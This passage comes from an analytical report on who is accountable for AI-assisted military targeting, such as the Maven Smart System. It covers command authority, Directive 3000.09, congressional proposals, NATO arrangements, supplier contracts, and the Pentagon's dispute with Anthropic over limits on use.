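Small changes to the facts would alter these answers. If the captain had seen the same tool misplace vehicles twice that week and said nothing, a charge of negligence would be much stronger, and a court that accepted recklessness as enough for a war crime might consider that charge too. If the captain had committed a crime, Article 28 would apply to the colonel if the colonel should have known about it and failed to act. If instead the captain had opened the images, recognised the tankers and nominated the depot anyway, a prosecutor would have evidence of intent.

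Now suppose the tool gave no link to the images and finding them took an hour. If the transporter seemed about to fire, the captain could reasonably say that checking them was not feasible. An investigator would then examine the conduct of the officer who accepted the tool without those links, and whether anyone had tested it with Firm A's model. Firm A's model worked correctly, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem. Firm B made the original error, but it did not plan or decide upon the attack, and its liability would depend mainly on its contract and the rules for suppliers.

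The captain is the easiest person to blame, because the images were available and the captain put the wrong target forward. That may be fair if the captain had been trained to open the images and had time to do so. But if the command had bought the tool so that planners could stop opening images, and had set its daily quota of targets accordingly, the captain would be a good example of Elish's crumple zone. The defence would then have a strong argument under Article 92 that the captain had neglected no duty, because the command had removed the duty to open the images.

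## Dividing command authority and oversight

If the captain's summary tool had no links to its images, an investigator would ask who accepted it without them. An armed force can answer quickly only if it recorded that person's name before anyone used the tool. Forces routinely record who may approve a strike. It is harder to identify who is responsible for other decisions, because at least four powers shape what a targeting pipeline does and different offices usually hold them.

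### Four powers over one system

Engagement authority lets a commander refuse a strike but not repair the tool that proposed it. Authority over how staff use the software covers which tools they can switch on, for which tasks, and what they must check. The data's owner can correct it. Whoever buys and maintains the system chooses suppliers, accepts updates and can withhold payment.

| Power | Maven Smart System | Maven Smart System NATO |
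| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving a strike | The commander with engagement authority or a delegate; the secretary of defense or the president if expected civilian harm is high | The allied commander, within rules the members agree; each member can hold back its own forces |
| Setting how staff may use the software | Pentagon policy and the Chief Digital and AI Office; probably each command for its own staff | Probably Allied Command Operations, with each member free to restrict its own officers |
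| Owning the data | The agency or service that produced each record | The member state or NATO body that produced each record |
| Buying and maintaining the system | The Chief Digital and AI Office oversees it; the Army handles contracts with Palantir | NATO's communications agency |

The division matters most when a fault arises between components. Suppose Firm A updates its detection model so that each label gives the time the model processed the image instead of the time the satellite took it. Firm B's language model still treats the timestamp as the time of capture, so it reports that a launcher photographed yesterday is in the quarry this morning. The summary is wrong even though each component meets its own specification.

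Under the 2022 split of Project Maven, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency would have been responsible for the detection model and the Chief Digital and AI Office for the text tool. Neither was clearly responsible for the time stamp passed between the model and the tool. The March 2026 memo gave the Chief Digital and AI Office oversight of the whole system, so one office should now answer for the fault. But the memo gave future contracts with Palantir to the Army, and under American procurement rules only a contracting officer can change what a supplier must deliver. The Chief Digital and AI Office could find the fault and still need the Army to order a repair that the contract didn't cover. If the geospatial agency kept the vision models, it would also have to agree.

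The official who oversees Maven will also lead the team that sets the standard for assessing it. Section 1533 of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy, creates a team to write a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models and a process for approving their uses. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the chief digital and AI officer leads this team, which must finish the framework by June 2027. The Pentagon then has until January 2028 to assess every major AI system, meaning one with at least 500 users a year. Maven has over 100,000 users, so it must be assessed, but the deadline falls more than a year after it was due to become a program of record.

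A single table row can make ownership of the language model look more settled than it is. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the chief digital and AI officer stated in a sworn declaration in June 2026 that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to Maven workflows during the first 96 hours of the Iran campaign. Anthropic's Claude was in use in the same campaign. An investigator could not tell from an entry reading "language model: Chief Digital and AI Office" which company's model wrote a given summary, or who had allowed staff to use it for that task.

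Responsibility for data is the most widely divided, because so many agencies and services feed the system. The Marine Corps message on Maven assigns ownership of its data to the Defense Department rather than Palantir, but it does not identify the office that must correct an outdated entry for a warehouse.

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes one proposed remedy, a register that ties every AI system and data asset to at least one identified legal person. According to the paper, existing protocols can show that software had technical permission to open a file or call another tool, but not under whose legal authority it did so or whether anyone had validly granted that authority. The difference between permission and authority will matter more if the Pentagon completes the network of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) that, according to NDTV, Stanley announced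 in June. An agent could then hold a valid login for the target database without any officer having decided that it should change entries there.

### One officer or several

The simplest way to assign ownership is to name one accountable officer for the whole system. That officer must answer for the time-stamp fault because it happened inside the system, and cannot use the fact that both components passed their tests as an excuse. The weakness is that nobody can follow every data source and every supplier's product in detail, so the officer will depend on what others report. The officer also needs authority over the components, including the power to delay an update or switch off a model. Without it, an officer who answers for Maven is in much the same position as the analyst in Elish's crumple zone, despite the higher rank.

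The alternative is to name an officer for each AI function, such as detection, summarising and the ranking of weapons, and to record every handover between them. Each officer can understand their own component well and is clearly responsible for faults inside it, but responsibility for the time-stamp fault is unclear unless the handover record covers it. A useful record would state what the detection officer promises to send, including what the time stamp means, what the summary officer assumes on receiving it, and who must warn whom before a change. If Firm A altered the time stamp without warning, the detection officer would have broken the promise. If the warning came and nobody acted on it, the summary officer would be at fault.

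Britain's armed forces faced this problem in aircraft safety. In 2006 a Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, probably because leaking fuel had reached a hot air duct. A fuel system that sometimes leaks and a very hot duct may each look tolerable when assessed separately, even though together they can start a fire. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 criticised BAE Systems, which had prepared the aircraft's safety case; QinetiQ, the independent adviser; and the Ministry of Defence's own project team. The ministry later introduced duty holders, senior officers who answer personally for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. Other people still maintain the engines and write the safety documents, but one person has to be satisfied with the combined risk.

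Britain's Ministry of Defence instead assigns responsibility for AI by organisation. JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI, requires defence organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who answer for how their organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI. If Army staff used an Army detection model with an Army summary tool, one officer would be responsible for both. If another part of the ministry supplied the detection model, two officers would be involved, and the time stamp would pass from one officer's area of responsibility to the other's.

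The ministry foresaw part of this difficulty in its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which calls for clear responsibility for each element of an AI-enabled system, from development to retirement, expressly including systems that combine AI and other components from several suppliers. This comes closer to giving each function an owner. Together, the two British documents assign owners to the parts and a senior officer to each organisation, but a pipeline that crosses organisations still needs someone to be responsible for all of it. Neither the owners nor the senior officers have engagement authority, so a Responsible AI Senior Officer cannot approve or stop a particular strike.

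Responsibility also tends to become vague as it moves down a hierarchy, and Australia addresses this by requiring accountable officers to document each delegation. With the time-stamp fault, an investigator could follow the delegations from the accountable officer to whoever managed each tool. If nobody had been assigned to check how the tools worked together, that task would presumably still belong to the officer. This default is valuable because an ordinary organisation chart has no rule for work that nobody listed. These defence officers are distinct from the "accountable officials" whom Australia's government-wide AI policy requires agencies to name, since that policy exempts the defence portfolio.

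American policy mostly assigns accountability by position. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, holds commanders, directors and heads of agencies accountable for meeting its obligations "at every level of command". It gives no rule for choosing between an agency head and a commander when their components fail together, so making everyone accountable can easily reproduce Thompson's problem of many hands.

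A pipeline like Maven would probably work better with one officer responsible for the whole and an owner under that officer for each function, with Australia's default applying to anything the handover records omit. This arrangement would take more time, since every substantial change would need a second signature. It would also have to record dates with names, because military officers often change posts every two or three years, and the person who accepted a tool may have left long before it contributes to a wrongful strike.

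### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapons and names the officials who must sign for a system before anyone uses it. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase refers to broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person does not have to control the weapon by hand, and might instead assess an area and release a weapon that then chooses its own targets there.

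An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials on two occasions. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before forces can use it, it needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Weapons must also work as intended in realistic conditions and stay within the time and area set by the commander. If they cannot stay within those limits, they must end the engagement or request further instructions. Some weapons need no senior review, including semi-autonomous ones and certain supervised defences against incoming missiles.

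The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. Congress has steadily asked for more information about such decisions. The 2024 defence act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports on approvals and deployments through 2029. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires an unclassified notice within 30 days of a waiver, with the reason and expected duration. The public still learns little, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about which weapons have gone through the process.

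Maven mostly falls outside these rules because of how the directive defines two terms. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Maven carries no weapon, and a person selects each target, so on the usual reading it is neither.

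The boundary is not entirely clear, because the functions that the directive lists for semi-autonomous weapons include identifying possible targets, cueing them to operators and ranking those already selected, all of which sound like Maven. A lawyer could argue that the software becomes part of a weapon system when it sends aiming data straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, as a Palantir representative described to Rozouvan. If that argument succeeded, the directive's general rules on design and testing would apply, but the six signatures would not be required, since the combination would still be semi-autonomous. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats the lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon as a serious gap in its own right.

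A single drone that picks its own targets needs approval from senior Pentagon officials, but software that helps staff choose thousands of targets does not, provided that a person approves each one. This distinction makes sense if that person makes a real decision, but much less sense if they have a few seconds and see only what the software shows.

Trump's memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators. Tan's July article discussed the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met its deadline.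 The requirements above come from the 2023 version.

### The revised targeting doctrine

Unlike the directive, the joint targeting doctrine covers planning and the choice of targets. Under the version the Pentagon approved in April 2026, commanders remain responsible whatever automated tool they use. According to NDTV, they answer for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area and for compliance with the law of war. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, and one appendix cautions that automation does not replace human thinking.

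The doctrine's new chapter on the future, by contrast, suggests that the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. It also foresees AI initiating actions under human monitoring, which would be a smaller step. The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not supply them. Directive 3000.09 would be the obvious place for them, but it does not cover most of the software in question.

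The current doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public version dates from 2018. Outsiders therefore have to rely on procedures that may have changed, which makes it harder to establish whether a particular officer followed the ones in force.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has tried to close the gap through the 2027 defence act. Section 1524 of the House bill would require the Pentagon to update its policy within a year and extend it to AI-enabled systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the committee's text named operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and engagement recommendations. The policy would have to include procedures for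 identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end each use of force.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". In conventional planning, he said, many people with different expertise check one another, whereas an AI system may weigh the same factors without anyone being able to see how. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, also wanted oversight but worried that restrictions would outlast their usefulness as the tools improved.

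The House wording would cover much of the launcher's path through Maven, because computer vision contributes to target development and the ranking algorithm does weaponeering. A general language model is harder to classify, because its maker did not build it to influence strikes. Its classification should depend on how the Pentagon intends to use it when installing it. Otherwise, the policy would not cover the most flexible component. An ordinary database would probably not be covered, even if it held the outdated entry that later misled everyone.

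Section 1647 of the Senate bill would put more of the rules for autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting into law. It would require these systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Just Security, this means they must be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the system's use of force, ensure compliance with the law, and understand the operational context. The Pentagon would sort systems into two risk tiers, each with a matching level of human judgment. Section 1653 would add regulations to keep every use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command.

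The definition fits weapons better than it fits Maven. An operator can terminate a drone's attack, but a language model that gives the wrong location for a launcher is not using force, so the operator has no attack to terminate. Just Security criticizes the bills more broadly for concentrating on the decision to engage and barely addressing risks that enter earlier, during target development and nomination. The House text names those earlier stages but lets the Pentagon decide what to require of them. The Senate text sets firmer requirements, but around a later stage.

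Among the separate Senate bills, Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act comes closest to requiring a named owner. According to Just Security, it would make the military name a commander who is legally accountable for a given engagement or a whole class of engagements. Allowing a whole class is a practical concession when forces strike hundreds of targets a day, but one officer could become accountable in advance for thousands of strikes without examining any of them. The bill would also do little about faults between components, because the designated commander directs the strike and does not run the software.

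None of this was law in early December 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, and the full Senate had not taken up its version by mid-November. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Senator Tim Kaine expected the act and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", as Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported, which ties the AI provisions to a dispute about money. Even the authority for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command looked doubtful by December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

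Both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, but the ideas would probably return. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Jack Reed, who co-sponsored the bill that section 1647 draws on, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee.

### Whether the law reserves targeting for the government

The 2026 act uses the phrase "inherently governmental function", meaning work that only federal employees or members of the armed forces may perform, in a provision on missile defence. Some accounts misread it as applying to targeting. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* interprets the provision as a rebuff to companies that wanted to own parts of the planned Golden Dome missile shield and sell the Pentagon a subscription. The same article criticises the act for failing to address subscriptions to surveillance and targeting tools, and gives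 Maven as an example. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a selective summary, lists no provision that reserves targeting for government personnel.

The error has limited effect on engagement authority. Federal procurement rules have long barred contractors from commanding military forces, so a Palantir employee could not lawfully approve a strike even without the new clause. It is less clear how to treat work that stops just short of a decision. A contractor who tunes the algorithm that ranks weapons, or who decides which detections appear first on an analyst's screen, can affect what the commander approves without commanding anyone.

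### When allies share a platform

NATO members can share software and still keep full command of their own forces. They place units under an allied commander for agreed tasks, and the North Atlantic Council, on which every member sits, approves the rules of engagement. Each country can add its own limits, called caveats. In Libya in 2011, Dutch F-16s patrolled under NATO command, but the Dutch government did not let them attack ground targets. Sweden, then a NATO partner but not a member, sent aircraft that dropped no bombs but took reconnaissance images that could help another country choose what to strike.

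Coalition headquarters often include a red card holder from each participating country, an officer who can refuse a mission for that country's forces. A refusal keeps the country out of an attack that its own law or policy forbids, but the commander can still assign the target to another country's aircraft.

The value of the veto depends on the quality of the officer's information. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 in the US-led coalition bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The explosives inside blew up, wrecked the surrounding district and killed dozens of civilians. A Dutch commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that the Netherlands had depended too heavily on its partners' information. A shared Maven could help the next red card holder, who would see the same map and underlying data as everyone else. It could also weaken the check, because two countries that verify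 a target against the same wrong entry have not verified it independently.

NATO's arrangement also separates the buyer from those who fight. Its communications agency holds the contract with Palantir, so it would naturally be responsible for a fault such as the changed time stamp, particularly when the detection model comes from another vendor. But the agency commands no aircraft, so the state whose pilot released the bomb would have to explain the strike, and might depend on the agency and a foreign company to do so. NATO's 2021 principles for AI call for clear human responsibility but do not specify how an agency and a member state should divide it.

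One person sometimes holds authority in two chains of command. By custom, the head of Allied Command Operations is an American general who also leads US European Command. That officer could approve one strike under NATO's rules and another under American rules, using a different version of Maven for each. A log that recorded only the general's name would not show which rules applied.

The software also has to account for national limits. Most NATO members have joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, but the United States has not. If the ranking algorithm put cluster munitions first for a column of launchers, an American officer might lawfully choose them but a Belgian officer could not. The platform could hide options that a particular user may not order, but someone would have to maintain the table of national limits and correct it whenever a government changed its policy. Like the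 other components, that table needs a named owner.

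## Setting the duties and limits of suppliers

The official who owns a component can demand from its supplier only what the law or a contract requires. If Firm A's contract did not require it to announce changes, it could alter the meaning of its time stamp without breaching the contract, and the detection officer would have no warning to pass on.

### What a contract can settle

A contract can state what the armed force may use a product for. Firm B might sell its language model for summarising reports but not for working out coordinates, because it has tested the model only on summaries. If a planning cell then used the model to locate targets, the officer who allowed it would have to explain why.

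The contract can also require the supplier to disclose known faults, both before and after the sale. Suppose Firm B finds that its model mixes up records when a summary covers more than fifty detections. Without a duty to disclose this, the firm has a commercial reason to keep quiet, especially if a competitor is bidding for the same work.

Suppliers should give notice when the meaning of their data changes, as well as when they release new software versions, because Firm A's altered time stamp might look trivial in a list of updates. Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that the state should control when it moves to a new model version, with the right to stay on the old one or go back to it.

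After a wrongful strike, investigators may need the exact version of a model, its test results, any logs on the supplier's servers and an engineer who can explain them. Suppliers regard much of this as trade secrets. They will more readily agree to provide it when they sign the contract than after a strike, when their lawyers expect a claim. Section 6602 of the 2026 defence act requires US intelligence agencies to draft template contract terms on technical data rights and reducing dependence on proprietary information but, as Tech Policy Press points out, does not require them to use those terms.

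Integrators often send engineers to work beside military users. A contract can forbid these engineers to change settings during an operation without an officer's approval, and can require a log of every change. Such a rule also protects the engineers, because civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. An engineer who adjusts the ranking of targets during a battle may come close to taking a direct part.

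Failures between products are the hardest to cover in a contract. In the time-stamp case, Firm A's detections and Firm B's summaries each met their specifications, so neither firm broke its contract. The government could make the integrator responsible for the whole system's performance and leave it to recover its costs from whichever supplier was at fault. Palantir, as the integrator, could fairly object when the government supplies a component that Palantir can't correct, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has done with vision models. A more workable clause would make Palantir responsible for checking that the components fit together and the agency responsible for telling Palantir about changes to its models.

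The government often has a contract only with the integrator, which must repeat each of these terms in its own agreements with suppliers. If Palantir promises investigators a model's test results but the model's maker hasn't agreed to give them to Palantir, the investigators may not get them.

### What a model supplier can see

A company that makes a language model may know very little about the strikes its model contributes to. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same problem in civilian industries. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, and customers may never hear of the weaknesses. Firms keep some of this knowledge to themselves for commercial reasons. Other risks arise only when products interact, so nobody knows of them until someone runs the combined system.

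Outsiders see even less. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations, but they acknowledge that such documents leave out private deals. A map of that kind could show that Anthropic worked with Palantir, but not which of Palantir's military tools used Claude.

In the litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that Anthropic only provides its model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, and cannot then view the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government version of Claude includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Its limits on military use are therefore promises that it cannot enforce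 by technical means.

Other suppliers may conclude from Anthropic's experience that it is safer not to ask how their systems are used. An Anthropic executive commented to a vendor of operational support software about the use of Claude in a particular operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later cited the comment as evidence that the company was a risk. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, the law or something else, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

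Keeping a supplier unaware that its model helps to nominate targets would be bad for accountability, because the supplier could not warn of the faults that matter most for targeting. The Pentagon could solve much of this problem by telling a few of the supplier's security-cleared staff what kind of task the model performs, without revealing particular operations.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

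US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's platform partners accepted a usage policy that allowed them to use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

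The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's ability to use data on Americans in mind. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

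Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from Pentagon work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the second implied that Claude was essential to national security.

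Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Iran campaign began on 28 February, with Claude still in Maven. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave officials 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which meant replacing Claude inside Maven.

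Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes that different courts review. The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The district court in California suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied the statute. By then, the government had backed away from its argument that Anthropic kept hidden access to deployed models. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026)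 reports that a senior official reaffirmed the blacklist a week later.

The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is worded more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. On 8 April, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend this second designation. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

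On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas said the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", in a list beginning with sabotage, should mean hostile or deceptive conduct. She warned that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked.

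Some of the majority's evidence looks weaker given the district court's findings. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The refusal probably occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version. Still, the appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, a standard that is easy to meet in a national security case.

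Both courts can be right about the statutes, because the statutes are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that the California court had reasonably found no bad motive. They disagree about the Constitution. Lin concluded that Anthropic's speech caused the designation, while the D.C. Circuit attributed it to Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term.

For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and may forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse thought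 it likely to grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The ruling affects many suppliers besides Anthropic. National Law Review warns that the government could designate a software company because it can push updates, or because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. A supplier that trains its model to refuse tasks the model performs badly might also qualify. Suppliers may therefore prefer to set their limits only in the contract, where they can do little to enforce them.

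### The terms of other suppliers

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The contract wording it published allows "all lawful purposes" but bars the Pentagon from using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. In July 2026 the company stated broader limits. Its principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions.

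Much less is public about Google and xAI. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. According to press accounts, its 2026 agreement on classified work permits use for any lawful government purpose and gives Google no right to veto operational decisions. xAI reportedly accepted the Pentagon's wording in February 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both companies' models are now on GenAI.mil alongside ChatGPT, but that platform handles unclassified work.

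| Supplier | Autonomous weapons | Mass surveillance of Americans | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Prohibited | Prohibited | Usage policy described in court findings |
| OpenAI | May not direct them; the published contract wording ties this to existing law and policy | Prohibited | Company statements and a contract excerpt |
| Google | Reportedly not intended without appropriate human oversight | Reportedly the same | Press accounts of the contract |
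| xAI | No separate limit reported | No separate limit reported | Press accounts |

OpenAI's contract wording depends heavily on the government's rules. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every shot, so a limit that applies only where policy requires human control may rule out very little. OpenAI said its contract fixed the relevant standards as they stood at signing, which would matter if the Pentagon later loosened the directive.

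None of these terms would clearly stop a language model from summarising detections or suggesting targets in Maven, because a person approves each strike. OpenAI's ban on high-stakes automated decisions comes closest, but it would apply only if a target nomination counts as a decision and the software made enough of it. The most public dispute over suppliers' limits therefore concerned uses only loosely related to the captain's mistake with the water depot.

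### Microsoft enforces its terms

A supplier that hosts its customer's data is in a stronger position than Anthropic was. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had stored recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to help prepare air strikes in Gaza.

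Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli military, and the Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

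An earlier Microsoft review, published that May, had found no evidence that its products had harmed people in Gaza, though the company admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. Microsoft acted only after journalists had found sources inside the unit. A supplier can enforce its terms, but it may need a leak to learn that a customer has broken them, and a customer with an alternative may lose little.

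### Who should decide the limits

Supporters of suppliers' limits argue mainly that suppliers know their own models. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and he did not claim to know better than the Pentagon how to run operations. Existing law may also lag behind what AI makes possible, as he argued about surveillance. A company is also ordinarily free to decline work, and the Pentagon is free to buy from someone else. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that its position strengthens the American lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

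The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* takes the government's side, arguing that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. It adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Wei and Shu reach a similar conclusion with less attention to motive. They argue that a supplier can shape military decisions through its restrictions, its updates, the threat of withdrawal and its control of what auditors see, even though a commander formally decides everything. Their technical remedy is for the state to own the software that routes tasks, applies rules and records approvals, and to treat each model as a replaceable part. They have not tested this design.

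Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to a restriction. If so, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because no commander can sensibly wait for a company's permission during an attack. But if both sides understand a restriction before an operation, the commander can plan around it, much as NATO commanders plan around national caveats, and can use another tool for the forbidden task.

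Allowing "any lawful use" is a less neutral compromise than it sounds, because it doesn't specify who decides what is lawful. In practice, the Pentagon's lawyers decide, and the law of armed conflict gives them considerable discretion, as the disputes over verification and honest mistakes illustrate.

The clause helps accountability in one way, by making the government plainly responsible for choosing how to use the model. Still, it would probably be better for Congress to set the outer limits and for suppliers to state in writing what their models cannot do well. Officials would then have to sign for any decision to use a model against that advice.

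### Palantir's claim that the military is responsible

Louis Mosley, Palantir's UK chief, told the BBC that the company's military customers are responsible for how the technology is used in combat. "That's not our role," he said, as quoted in *Not our role* (Gülen, 2026). This is correct as a statement about engagement authority.

It is less convincing about the steps leading up to the approval. Palantir's design choices can affect whether a planner sees how old a database entry is, whether a summary links to the original images, and which option appears first. The military can ask for changes to any of these, but only if someone notices that something is missing.

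Tech Policy Press argues that licensing gives the integrator more leverage, because it discourages the military from building its own expertise in the system. The same article cites an Army memo on a battlefield communications system that Anduril, Palantir and others were building. The Army's chief technology officer called that system a "black box" and found that the service could not control who had access to what. The Army says it has since dealt with these problems.

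Poland's purchase of Maven shows how much control a customer can take back from a supplier. On 27 November 2026, its government signed a five-year deal worth about $300 million, and the defence minister said that all servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* argues that the location of the servers does not determine who writes and updates the software, or what Poland could do if it wanted to leave after three years. If a Polish strike went wrong because of an error in the data, Poland could investigate on its own, but it would need Palantir's help to investigate an error in the code unless the contract gives Polish investigators access to the code.

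A fair division would make each party explain the choices it controlled. Suppose Palantir's designers left the date of the warehouse entry off the screen. The commander would still have to account for the strike, but Palantir should have to explain the omission. If the military had asked Palantir to remove the date to save space, the officer who made the request should explain it instead.

### The liability that remains

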